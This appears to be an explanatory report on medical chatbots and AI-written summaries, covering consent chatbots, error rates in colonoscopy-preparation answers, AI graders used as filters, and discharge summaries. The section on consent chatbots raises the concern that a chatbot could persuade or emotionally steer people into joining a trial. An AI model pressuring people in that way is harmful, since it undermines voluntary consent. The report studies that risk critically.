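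Another 18 of the disputed questions concerned something the consent form didn't clearly cover. GPT-4's summaries also tended to go wrong where the form lacked information the prompt asked for. A prompt should therefore allow the model to report that the form doesn't cover a point. Research teams could also use these gaps to improve the form.

Chatbots have the weakest evidence in relation to their risks, since staff can't correct a generated answer before the person reads it.

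### Whether a chatbot may take consent alone

Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*, set out the arguments for and against using chatbots to explain studies. One argument in favour is that people can use a chatbot whenever they like and ask it to explain randomisation as often as they need, whereas a researcher may have limited time. A chatbot can also keep a full transcript. Most conversations between researchers and participants go unrecorded, so nobody can check what researchers leave out or exaggerate.

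Privacy is another advantage. A patient may hesitate to ask her own doctor whether refusing to join will affect her care, and asking a chatbot may be easier. Giorgi and colleagues mention deference to authority and the wish to seem a "model" participant as reasons people hold back. Patients will probably lose this advantage if they think their doctor reads the transcripts, so researchers should tell them who does.

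The chatbot may invent an answer, which is the most familiar objection, but it may also never mention a risk because the person didn't ask about it. Allen and colleagues suggest a mixed design, with all the required information in fixed text and the model only elaborating on it. This deals with omissions but not with bad elaborations. If someone reads about a risk of bleeding and the chatbot then tells them it's nothing to worry about, they may well remember the reassurance.

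Some ethicists worry more about persuasion. A company that needs to fill a trial could design its chatbot to encourage people to join, and a model that adapts to people's emotions might encourage them without anyone intending it. Allen and colleagues cite a call for an immediate ban, on the grounds that this influence is "incompatible with the kind of voluntary consent" that research requires. They reply that researchers persuade people too, and that a chatbot should be no more or less persuasive than a person. People can at least see the persuasion in a chatbot's transcripts.

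The comparison with researchers is fair, but a prompt that makes a chatbot pushy affects everyone who uses it, not just the people one researcher would meet. Allen and colleagues also think that persuasion would be hard to measure, because a chatbot may raise enrolment just by being easier to reach. A trial could avoid this problem by inviting people in the same way and then randomising them to a chatbot or a researcher. If more people joined after talking to the chatbot but understood the study no better, there would be good reason to suspect undue influence. In any case, developers shouldn't use enrolment to measure the chatbot's success.

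A text chatbot also can't see that someone is close to tears, or that a relative is answering for them. Allen and colleagues doubt that software for reading facial expressions would solve this. They also limit their discussion to competent adults, which leaves out the serious problem that a chatbot working alone can't reliably tell who is competent. A person with early dementia may give fluent replies and agree to everything. This is a realistic possibility for RESPECT, because the study it explains is about cognitive impairment.

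Allen and colleagues hold researchers fully accountable for a consent process run by a chatbot, as if they had conducted it themselves, and developers responsible for design failures. But a researcher who never sees the conversation can't correct a misunderstanding before the study begins, and having staff read every transcript would use up much of the time the chatbot saves. Allen and colleagues suggest reading a random sample, along with any conversations that the model flags as showing confusion or hesitation. They also propose compensating people harmed by a chatbot's errors without requiring proof of who was at fault.

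They prefer a hybrid arrangement in which a researcher first meets the person, who can then choose the usual process, a chatbot or both. The chatbot produces a personal information sheet for the participant and a report for the researcher. However, people may sign on the chatbot's platform, and a follow-up conversation with a researcher is optional. People who have misunderstood the study without realising it are unlikely to ask for one.

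In a stricter version, the chatbot would explain the study and a person would always take the consent. Some hospitals are trying something close to this for treatment. In Berlin, Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025) studied consent consultations for hip replacement in which patients used a chatbot under a doctor's supervision (*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

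How strict the arrangement should be depends largely on what the chatbot replaces. Participants in anonymous online surveys currently get only a form, which many barely read, so a chatbot with checked answers could hardly make consent worse. In a drug trial, it would replace a conversation with a researcher, which is one of the few consent aids with reasonable evidence behind it. The chatbot could instead explain the basics before the meeting, leaving the researcher more time to ask what the person expects from the trial, make sure they know they can refuse, and notice whether they seem able to decide.

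## Measuring errors when patients ask about a procedure

Patients preparing for a colonoscopy will probably have questions, and a wrong answer can spoil the procedure. Kaumenova and colleagues made the most detailed measurement so far of how often generative chatbots answer such questions wrongly. They used simulated patients, which made a large test possible but limits what a hospital can learn from the results about real patients.

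### How the researchers produced the conversations

Each of five language models held 250 conversations, playing both the patient and the chatbot. The chatbot's prompt contained the hospital's full instructions and told the model to reason before answering. Each conversation had three to seven turns (a turn is one question and its reply) and was set on a date 1 to 21 days before the procedure. The researchers chose dates in the last five days, when the diet restrictions apply, twice as often as earlier ones.

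A model repeatedly asked to invent patients' questions tends to produce the same few. The researchers therefore chose at random whether to prompt it for a question about food, a question about another subject such as sedation, or a follow-up question. The model wrote ten questions each time, and a program picked one at random. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, this raised the share of distinct word pairs in the questions from 24% to 39%. A hospital that uses a model to write its own test questions could easily do the same.

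An attending physician, a medical resident and a medical student then rated 200 conversations, 50 from each of four models, without knowing which model had produced them. All three rated 50 of the conversations, and the resident and the student divided the other 150. In the 50 that all three rated, they agreed on 82% of the replies. That agreement is high enough to distinguish a good model from a poor one, but the exact error rates of the best models probably depend somewhat on who did the rating.

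### What counted as an error

The raters compared each reply with the hospital's instructions. A reply counted as correct only if it had no errors of any kind. The researchers observed the omission shown in the table, but the other examples are illustrations.

| Type of error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Doesn't fit the timeline | Telling a patient 12 days ahead that spinach is already forbidden |
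| Extraneous but correct | True, but not in the instructions | Adding that spinach contains iron |
| Extraneous and incorrect | False, and not in the instructions | Adding that spinach contains no fibre |
| Reasoning | Contradicts the instructions or draws a wrong conclusion from them | Allowing a purple sports drink, which the instructions rule out |
| Omission | Leaves out something essential or helpful | Not mentioning the limit on drinking in the last two hours |
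| Other | Irrelevant, garbled or ambiguous | Answering a question the patient didn't ask |

An error counted as harmful if following the reply could plausibly lead to a poorly cleaned bowel, a broken rule about medicines or fasting, or a cancelled procedure. The purple drink and the missing limit on drinking would both count as harmful. The early ban on spinach would not, because the patient would only stop eating spinach a week too soon.

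Omissions are the hardest type of error to judge, because every word of the reply may be true. If a patient asks a week before the procedure whether they can eat yoghurt, the chatbot can correctly say yes, but the instructions forbid dairy products on the day before. The researchers counted a failure to mention such a restriction as an error. A hospital with a looser rule for counting omissions would give the same chatbot a better score, so anyone comparing two products needs to know how the testers treated them.

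### Accuracy by reply and by conversation

Turn-level accuracy is the share of replies with no error, and conversation-level accuracy is the share of conversations with no error. The gap between them is large. The last column shows the conversation-level accuracy expected if every conversation had five turns and errors occurred at random.

| Model (rated by people) | Correct replies | Error-free conversations | Expected for five turns |
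|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 93.5% | 76% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.8% | 62% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1% | 38% | 29% |
| Mistral Large | 68.1% | 18% | 15% |

The expected figure is the chance of a correct reply raised to the power of the number of turns. For GPT-4.1, 0.908 to the fifth power is about 0.62, which is what the raters found. The other models did slightly better than expected, partly because their errors clustered a little in the same conversations.

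By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 would get through only about 38% of ten-question conversations without an error. For 95% of five-question conversations to be free of errors, a chatbot must answer about 99% of questions correctly. A supplier who advertises "over 90% accuracy" is almost certainly quoting the share of individual questions answered correctly, and a buyer should also ask for the share of conversations without an error.

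With 50 conversations per model, the conversation-level figures are rough. The true value for o3 could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. Its lead over GPT-4.1 in correct replies could easily be due to chance (p=0.28), but its leads over Llama and Mistral are unlikely to be. The strict marking made little difference, since counting true but extraneous information as correct raises o3's turn-level accuracy only to 94.4%.

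### Fewer errors, but as many harmful ones

Conversation-level accuracy gives a stray fact about iron the same weight as a missing fasting rule, so harmful errors need to be counted separately. GPT-4.1 made 28 errors and o3 made 17, but 11 were harmful in each case. Because o3 made fewer harmless errors, it had the largest share of harmful ones, at 65%.

The share of errors that are harmful is a poor basis for choosing a model, because it rises whenever a developer removes harmless errors. With only 17 errors, it is also very uncertain. The number of replies containing a harmful error is more useful, and o3 had no advantage there, with 10 of 231 replies compared with 9 of 250 for GPT-4.1. If o3's ten harmful replies each came from a different conversation, one in five of its simulated patients received advice that could have spoiled the procedure.

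The researchers don't explain why o3's remaining errors were so often harmful. Three of the 17 were true but extraneous statements, which are harmless by definition, and 11 of the other 14 could have caused harm. A strong model may get most minor details right but still sometimes omit or misapply an important rule.

Omissions were the most common type of error overall. Mistral had 29 replies with an omission, Llama 23 and GPT-4.1 12. For o3 there were only four, level with its reasoning errors and its false additions. Typical harmful omissions were:

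- the need for someone to drive the patient home
- the ban on red or purple liquids the day before
- the rules for diabetes tablets
- the advice to call the hospital after eating a forbidden food by mistake

The chatbot in this study only answered questions, so if a reply did not mention needing a driver, the patient might never hear about it. An AI guide that shows every patient the approved text at the right time would make many of these omissions less dangerous. It would help less with false statements, because they would conflict with the approved text and leave the patient with two different instructions.

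All the models were less accurate in the last five days before the procedure, when there is also less time to correct an error. Even the stronger models failed to detect when a question was ambiguous about time. If a patient asks what she can eat "this Sunday", that day may fall before or after the restrictions begin, and the model needs today's date to determine which. A program that gives the model the calendar dates of each step should prevent most of these mistakes.

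### GPT-5.1 and the AI grader

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 after the human raters had finished, so only an AI grader, DeepSeek-R1, judged it. DeepSeek-R1 graded all 250 conversations from each model and found no errors in 93.1% of GPT-5.1's replies and 72.8% of its conversations. For o3, the figures were 90.7% and 63.2%, so GPT-5.1 was probably better (p=0.04 for replies). But GPT-5.1's 93.1% can't be compared with the 93.5% that people gave o3, because the graders differed. Nobody judged how many of GPT-5.1's errors were harmful.

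The grader was mediocre. On 252 replies that the experts had also rated, it caught 58% of the errors, and 56% of the replies it marked as wrong really were wrong. These figures imply that there were about 40 errors, and that the grader caught 23, missed 17 and raised 18 false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 86.1%, only slightly higher than the 84% that a program approving every reply would have reached.

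Some of the false alarms were justified. The grader flagged a reply that wrongly described Tylenol as an anti-inflammatory drug. The experts had accepted the reply because the real danger before a colonoscopy comes from blood thinners such as warfarin. The grader also flagged a reply about instant ramen that didn't specify low-fibre noodles. Kaumenova and colleagues suggest that an AI grader may be better than experts at checking strict agreement with a text. They may be right, but the grader still missed 17 errors.

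Choosing a different grader would not have helped much, since the researchers found no significant difference between the four they tried. (The published figures for Llama as a grader fit its accuracy only if two of them have changed places. In that case it caught 63% of the errors, more than DeepSeek-R1, but raised about twice as many false alarms.)

Two of the automatic conversation-level figures are hard to believe. According to the grader, Mistral gave 477 wrong replies, yet 150 of its 250 conversations had no error. That would put all 477 in the other 100 conversations, nearly five in each, although the average conversation had only five turns. In the human raters' sample, by contrast, Mistral's 80 wrong replies were spread over 41 of the 50 conversations.

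The other doubtful figure comes from a test in which o3 answered questions written by Llama. The grader marked 92.4% of the replies and 92.8% of the conversations as free of errors, which would mean that 93 wrong replies fell in only 18 conversations. Kaumenova and colleagues conclude that the errors were concentrated in a few conversations. A counting mistake seems at least as likely, and it would be unwise to rely on either figure. The figure for replies is more believable, and it addresses the reasonable worry that a model playing both parts might write itself easy questions, since o3 did slightly better on Llama's questions than on its own.

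### Replacing doubtful answers with a deferral

The researchers also tried using the AI grader as a safety filter. Whenever it marked a reply as wrong, a program replaced the reply with advice to contact the health care provider. They tested this only on finished conversations that people had rated.

| Model | Replies | Wrong, before and after | Harmful, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 251 | 80 → 27 | 33 → 11 |
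| Llama 3.3 70B | 237 | 52 → 29 | 30 → 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 23 → 15 | 9 → 8 |
| o3 | 231 | 15 → 12 | 10 → 9 |

The filter removed two thirds of Mistral's wrong replies but only a fifth of o3's. The grader's 58% is an average over all four models, so it overstates how well the filter works on strong models, which matter most because a hospital would start with one. A strong model's errors are presumably subtler, and another model is more likely to miss them too.

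The table also doesn't show how often the filter replaced a good answer, because the researchers counted every deferral as correct. In the full set of conversations, the grader marked 9.3% of o3's replies as wrong. At that rate, it would have flagged about 21 of the 231 replies here, of which only three were errors by the experts' standard. About 18 patients' questions would therefore have gone to staff needlessly to remove one harmful reply. Mistral, a weaker model, still gave 11 harmful replies with the filter, so it was no safer than a strong model without it.

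### Newer models and repeated questions

All of these models are now old, and as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with models released that year. Current models very likely make fewer errors on the same questions, but we don't know how many of those errors are harmful. The comparison of o3 with GPT-4.1 is a reason not to assume that harmful errors fall as fast as total errors.

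A single accuracy figure also calls for caution because the colonoscopy study asked each model each question only once, while thousands of patients may put the same question to a hospital's chatbot in slightly different words. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this consistency in 18 models, using 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. All five solved every group of related questions at least once in four tries, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably.

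A colonoscopy chatbot would probably show a smaller gap, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions whose original version at least one of five models had answered wrongly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from problems with visual perception, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. But the lesson for testing also applies to text. A hospital should put each important question to its chatbot several times and in several wordings, and count the question as passed only if every answer is right.

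If 300 test replies contain no harmful error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, about one in 20 five-question conversations would contain a harmful error. A demonstration with 20 or 30 good answers is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

### What simulated patients leave out

The simulated patients in the colonoscopy study knew they had a question and asked it clearly. A patient who brings the second half of her laxative to the hospital doesn't ask when to drink it, because she thinks she knows. A test that only scores the chatbot's answers can't detect this problem. The simulated patients also had no specified illnesses or medicines, so the study provides little evidence about people whose preparation is complicated.

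A large experiment shows how far results with real people can differ. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

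When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group, which worked without a model. The two groups did about equally well at choosing the right level of care.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's opening message left out some of the information the model needed, and in seven of those the person supplied more later. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition roughly two thirds to three quarters of the time, but they also mentioned wrong ones, and people often failed to pick out the right one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice a great deal. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around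 the brain in very similar terms; one was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers then replaced the people with simulated ones, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Simulated and real people also found different scenarios easy, so a developer could not have used the simulation to find where real people would struggle. The simulation only weakly predicted people's results on the level of care.

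Bean and colleagues used models from 2024, and working out a diagnosis is harder than following a bowel-preparation sheet. A hospital's chatbot already has the instructions, so the patient doesn't have to describe symptoms before it can help. But some of the same failures can still occur. A patient with diabetes may not mention it when she asks whether she can have apple juice, or she may overlook a correct answer in the middle of a long reply. The comparison with the control group is also relevant, because a hospital's patients already have a leaflet and a phone number, and a chatbot should do better than those.

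Real questions also tend to be short. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) used questions that people commonly type into search engines, such as "How do you fix numbness?" Physicians rated 888 answers from four chatbots of late 2024. Depending on the chatbot, they found 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers problematic and 5% to 13% unsafe. These rates don't apply to an AI guide, since the chatbots had no approved text and only one physician rated each answer. But the study counted failing to ask for a missing fact as a type of error, which the colonoscopy study didn't do and probably should have. When a patient asks "Can I take my tablets?", answering without first finding out which tablets is a mistake, even if the answer happens to be right.

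Early testing should use simulated patients to find and fix obvious errors inexpensively. Before anyone relies on the chatbot, testers should also watch real patients use it and record what the patients do as well as what the chatbot writes.

### Whether patients prepare better

A chatbot that made no errors would still be of little use if it didn't help patients prepare better for their procedure. Kaumenova and colleagues expect that answering patients' questions will help them do so. They cite a text-message programme at the University of Pennsylvania whose benefit disappeared when patients could no longer ask questions.

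*Effect of Text Messaging on Bowel Preparation and Appointment Attendance* (Mahmud, Asch and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which 367 patients received automated messages in the week before a colonoscopy, telling them what to do and when, while 386 got only the usual care. Of the patients who received the messages, 53.1% came to their appointment with a well-prepared bowel, compared with 54.4% of those who did not. Attendance had improved in an earlier pilot with nearly identical messages, where patients could text questions that staff answered within 24 hours.

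The missing answers are a possible but weak explanation. The pilot had 21 patients, all willing volunteers, and the researchers compared their attendance with the clinic's usual attendance instead of that of a randomised group. Mahmud and colleagues point out that the volunteers may have been more careful than most patients, and that staff could give more attention to so few. In the larger trial, about two thirds of patients in both groups also had a phone call from staff, so there was less for the messages to improve.

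Other trials suggest that messages can help without much conversation. Ganayem and colleagues list the inability to answer questions as a drawback of text messages, but they also cite seven trials, with 5,889 patients, in which 81.7% of those who got messages were adequately prepared, compared with 75.7% of the others. Much of the benefit may come from sending a reminder at the right time. A trial of a chatbot should therefore compare it with timed messages, because doing better than a leaflet would not show that the conversation had helped.

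Nobody seems to have published such a trial. Azmi, Abdul Jalal and colleagues (2025) have published the plan for the closest one, a Malaysian trial, in *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial*. They planned to randomise 96 patients to counselling with ChatGPT or with staff. The chatbot gives the diet, laxative times and fasting rules as fixed text, and uses the model for clarifications. Endoscopists who don't know which counselling a patient had then score bowel cleanliness from 0 to 9.

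The planned completion date was 2 February 2026, according to the trial's registry entry, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology May Help Patients to Understand Bowel Preparation Better*. No results seem to have appeared by December 2026. When they do, several features of the plan will affect what they mean:

- The trial tests whether the chatbot is "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a set margin, here 1.1 points. Ganayem and colleagues describe a trial in which a smartphone app raised the average score from 6.5 to 7.5. The margin thus treats a loss as large as that app's whole benefit as acceptable.
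- The plan is unclear about whether the chatbot replaces staff counselling or comes on top of it. If patients in the chatbot group also talk to staff, a good result will not show that the chatbot can do the job alone.
- Each question starts a new session, so the model can't use what the patient wrote before. This prevents drift in long conversations, but a follow-up such as "and what about milk?" may make no sense to it.
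- The trial leaves out patients who need a customised preparation, for instance because of kidney disease, and those with dementia or severe anxiety.

The plan has a sensible scheme for grading the chatbot's errors. A critical error could directly injure the patient, such as a dangerous interval between doses, and a single case suspends that part of the chatbot. A major error could make the preparation inadequate, and a minor error affects only wording or layout. However, clinicians review a random 10% of sessions, or about five of the 48 patients in the chatbot group. If one session in 20 contained a critical error, the reviewers would have roughly a three in four chance of seeing none.

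Trials are also scarce outside colonoscopy. A review described in KeAi's *Clinical trials on AI language model use in digestive healthcare* (2026) found only 14 randomised trials of language models across digestive disease, and ten of them were still under way.

*Use of an AI Image Recognition–Based Smartphone App in Personalized Bowel Preparation* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested an app that Chinese patients used to photograph their stool and find out whether their bowel was clean enough to stop taking the laxative. Patients with the app drank an average of 1,246 ml of solution, compared with 1,586 ml in the control group. They were about as likely to be adequately prepared (93.3% against 88.8%) and had fewer side effects. The image-recognition program doesn't give explanations or answer questions, so the trial doesn't show whether a language model gives safe answers. The program could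 be used alongside an AI guide to check the result of the preparation instead of relying on the patient's account of it.

Determining whether a chatbot helps would take a much larger trial than the Malaysian one. In the pooled text-message trials, the messages raised the share of patients who were adequately prepared from 75.7% to 81.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a similar improvement, researchers would need about 730 patients in each group. They should count everyone they invite, including patients who never open the chatbot or miss the appointment. Otherwise the chatbot group would consist mainly of people who were likely to prepare well anyway.

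## Measuring errors in plain-language summaries

A hospital produces a plain-language summary by sending the doctor's discharge summary to a language model with a prompt that sets the reading level, length and format. *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this with GPT-4 at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group. Physicians on the team spent six weeks refining the prompt and settled on one page of questions and answers. The model's versions averaged 338 words, down from 1,520 in the originals.

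Shortening a text by more than three quarters probably removes a lot of repetition, but it may also remove an instruction the patient needs.

### Omissions, inaccuracies and inventions

Omitting a single instruction about a medicine can put a patient at risk. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes a patient whose doctor had changed several medicines and replaced atenolol with metoprolol. One model wrote discharge instructions that didn't mention medicines. Another, trained with more detailed instructions, included metoprolol but not the instruction to stop atenolol. Both drugs slow the heart, so a patient who still has atenolol at home could take a dangerous combination.

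An inaccuracy distorts something in the original. One NYU summary mentioned "water pills for heart problems", which could sound like a bout of heart failure, when the patient was only resuming their usual medicines. An invention, which researchers usually call a hallucination, adds something with no basis in the original, such as a painkiller that nobody prescribed.

Patients have some chance of noticing an invention or an inaccuracy. They can compare the painkiller in the summary with what the pharmacy gave them, and they know whether they came to hospital with chest pain. But if the summary omits the instruction to stop taking atenolol, they have no reason to question it unless they already know they should stop. Zaretsky and colleagues worry less about omissions than about inventions, because patients can also see the original document. This seems too optimistic, since someone who needs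 the plain version is unlikely to find the missing line in 1,520 words of medical shorthand.

### The early results

Zaretsky and colleagues had two resident physicians check each of 50 GPT-4 summaries against the originals, for a total of 100 reviews. GPT-4 had lowered the average reading level from eleventh grade to sixth. The residents called the summary completely accurate in 54 reviews and entirely complete in 56, and they had safety concerns in 18. Of the 46 reviews that reported an inaccuracy, 24 described an omission and only four described invented information. The researchers suspect that their prompt caused many of the omissions by favouring short, readable text.

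These summaries explained what had happened in hospital. NYU puts what the patient should do at home in a separate document, so the study provides little evidence about errors in instructions.

*The quality and safety of using generative AI*, from the Sydney Health Literacy Lab, tested instructions that GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote from 100 discharge summaries. The researchers found potentially harmful problems caused by the model in 18 of the 100, including invented information in six and medicines it had added in three.

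The figure of 18 means different things in the two studies. In Sydney, 18% of the documents had a potentially harmful problem. At NYU, the 18 reviews could have concerned as few as nine of the 50 summaries (18%), if both residents always objected to the same ones, or as many as 18 (36%).

The NYU residents also often disagreed. The two reviewers of each summary agreed on whether it was completely accurate only 48% of the time. Reviewers who gave out the same number of top marks at random would have agreed about half the time. It follows that both reviewers approved 14 of the 50 summaries, only one approved 26, and neither approved 10. A hospital could therefore report that either 28% or 80% of the summaries were accurate, depending on whether it required two approvals or one.

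NYU Langone Health announced the result as 54% of notes and said providers wouldn't have to change anything in more than half of the summaries. Two residents agreed for only 14 of the summaries that nothing needed changing.

### Errors per sentence, per document and per review

The same errors can look rare or common depending on the unit used to measure them. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 notes that a model had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. The published rates are per sentence, which makes them look low. Inventions were 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and omissions were 3.45% of the sentences in the much longer transcripts. The other rows of the table are calculated from the same counts.

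| Way of counting | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Average per note, counting only errors that could change the diagnosis or treatment | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The average note lacked nearly four relevant facts, and there were about two serious omissions for every three notes. Some notes probably had more than one, so the share with at least one was probably below two-thirds, but it can't be calculated from the published totals. Hospitals most need to know that share, because each patient gets one document.

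*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for reporting such studies, cites rates of invented content from 1.47% to 61.6%. The low end matches the share of sentences with invented content that Asgari and colleagues reported, so a reader can't tell how much of the range reflects differences in model quality and how much reflects differences in the unit counted.

Average ratings also don't show how common or serious errors are. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, raters scored how far they agreed that a set of instructions contained harmful or incorrect information. The average was 1.64 for ChatGPT-4.0 and 2.41 for a small Llama model, where lower is better. These scores rank the models, but 1.64 could come from mild doubts about many instructions or from serious errors in a few.

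Counting errors carefully is also slow. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts marked every made-up detail in 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by models. Each expert spent 70 hours on the task, or about 20 minutes per summary.

### What newer models get wrong

*An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* says that earlier models produced harmful errors in discharge materials in up to 18% of cases, and that newer models have reduced this risk. The reduction is very likely real, but nobody seems to have published a count of errors in patient summaries by a model released in 2026.

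The conference abstract *Large language models improve readability and quality* reports the most encouraging recent result for patients' documents. Physicians compared three after-visit summaries for each of 50 patients without being told who or what had written them. They saw no potential for harm in 96% of Microsoft Copilot's summaries, 90% of those by Gemma 3n, a small Google model, and 80% of those by physicians. However, only one reviewer judged each patient's summaries. Given how much the NYU residents disagreed, a second reviewer might have produced rather different figures.

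In *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had junior doctors in China revise instructions that DeepSeek-V3.2 had drafted for 101 patients. Four experts compared the results with instructions that other junior doctors had written unaided. The assisted version scored at least one point higher on a five-point scale for 100 of the patients. The experts could easily tell which version was which, and they rated quality instead of counting errors.

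Hospitals that can't send patient data outside sometimes run a smaller model on their own computers, but these models may not be good enough. In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in Lausanne, and clinicians' ratings of the models' patient-friendly notes generally ranged from dissatisfied to neutral.

More error counts come from summaries that clinicians read. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, physicians gave safety feedback on 100 model-written summaries. According to TechTarget, they reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and inventions in 2%, and saw no potential for harm in about 88%. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 Belgian clinicians checked 30 summaries item by item. Missing information was again the most common error. The section on medicines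 had the most inventions, the lowest scores and the most disagreement among the clinicians.

The number of omissions found depends heavily on how thoroughly reviewers search for them. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built a program that lists important sentences from a patient's record that a summary doesn't cover. They showed two clinicians the top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful omissions. The Stanford pilot's physicians, who had no such list, reported omissions in only a quarter of summaries. The two studies used different documents and models, and requiring only one clinician's confirmation is a lenient standard, but readers without a list probably still overlook many omissions.

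### How physicians compare

Physicians also leave things out and get things wrong, so a model's error rate should be compared with theirs. The best comparison comes from *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study from the University of California, San Francisco. In it, 22 physicians compared two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one written by a physician and one by a model, without knowing which was which.

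The model's accounts contained an average of 2.91 errors, compared with 1.82 in the physicians'. Most of the difference came from omissions (1.75 against 0.86), and the model's accounts contained no more invented information than the physicians'. The reviewers liked both versions about equally. Individual errors were equally harmful on average, but the model made more of them, so its accounts got a higher overall score for potential harm. Both scores were low, at 0.84 for the model and 0.36 for the physicians on a scale from 0 to 7.

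These accounts were for clinicians, who can check the record when something seems missing. Patients need fewer details but are less able to fill a gap, so the figures don't apply directly to plain-language summaries.

A plain-language summary can only be as complete as the document the model rewrites. If a discharge summary lacks an instruction, the patient's version will lack it too, and comparing the two will not reveal the omission.

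### Whether readers understand more

Plain-language summaries help people understand. In a study in *NEJM AI*, summarised by 2 Minute Medicine, Kumar and colleagues had 553 adults read four discharge notes, two in their original form and two that GPT-4 had translated into plain language. Readers scored 1.2 points higher on the translated notes in a four-question multiple-choice test. The gains were larger among Black and Hispanic participants and people who reported lower health literacy.

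The study probably overstates the benefit patients would get in a hospital. The researchers chose the most readable and comprehensible translations for the test, whereas patients would get whatever the model produced. Of the 1,039 people who enrolled, 486 didn't finish. Black people and people without a bachelor's degree were more likely to drop out, so the study lost many of those who might benefit most.

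The Turin study *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* also found that participants understood a GPT-4 letter better than a traditional one. The participants were 341 adults recruited online and 791 medical and nursing students.

In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what readers missed. Forty-eight people who work as simulated patients in medical training read an ordinary discharge letter and GPT-4's version of it, in random order. They then answered open questions with the letter still available. Physicians had listed 24 safety-related items for each of the three letters.

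| Readers' answers | Ordinary letter | GPT-4 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Item fully reported | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Item partly reported | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Item not reported | 34.8% | 24.3% |
| Medication items fully reported | 50.8% | 66.9% |

Readers of the GPT-4 letters still missed nearly a quarter of the items. They improved least on advice about lifestyle and managing the disease.

The comparison also leaves out the model's omissions. GPT-4 had dropped five of the 72 items, and the researchers excluded these for both kinds of letter. Suppose that readers of the ordinary letters would have reported the five as often as the rest. If the five count as missed for the GPT-4 letters, the share of unreported items there rises from 24.3% to about 29.6%. The advantage over the ordinary letter then shrinks from 10.5 percentage points to about five. (The group's earlier study of the same letters, *What's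 Going On With Me*, counted 11 items as not included, so the true advantage may be smaller still.)

An incomplete text that patients understand better can therefore still be a gain on average, but it may be a serious loss for a particular patient. The patient whose doctor replaced atenolol had instructions about six medicines. At the rates in the table, such a patient would fully grasp about 3.0 of the six instructions from an ordinary letter and 4.0 from a complete plain-language one. Without the line about atenolol, the plain-language letter would still convey slightly more than the ordinary one, at 3.3 instructions, but the patient's chance of learning to stop atenolol would fall from about 51% to zero.

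A comprehension test based on the plain-language summary would not reveal errors in the summary, because a patient who had understood it could answer every question correctly. Researchers should write the questions from the original document, before anyone has seen the model's summary.

It is also unclear whether better understanding changes what patients do at home. A randomised trial at NYU gave some patients instructions written by GPT-4 at discharge, along with the usual documents. The registry entry, NYU Langone Health's *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries*, lists the trial as completed with 61 patients but contains no results, and none seem to have appeared by December 2026. About 30 patients received the model's instructions, so the trial could show whether people like and understand them but would probably miss an uncommon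 harmful error. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dresden team's plans for two trials of translations that undergo a medical check before patients see them.

### Checking a summary before release

A sensible procedure for checking a summary before the patient sees it has three steps:

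1. Staff decide which items must survive: every medicine started, stopped or changed, with its dose; appointments; test results still to come; warning signs and whom to call; and any limits on food, driving or activity. A program or a member of staff fills in this list from the patient's record before reading the model's text.
2. The checker looks for every listed item in the summary, which finds omissions, and then traces every statement in the summary back to the source, which finds inaccuracies and inventions.
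3. A clinician who knows the patient reads the result, corrects it and signs it.

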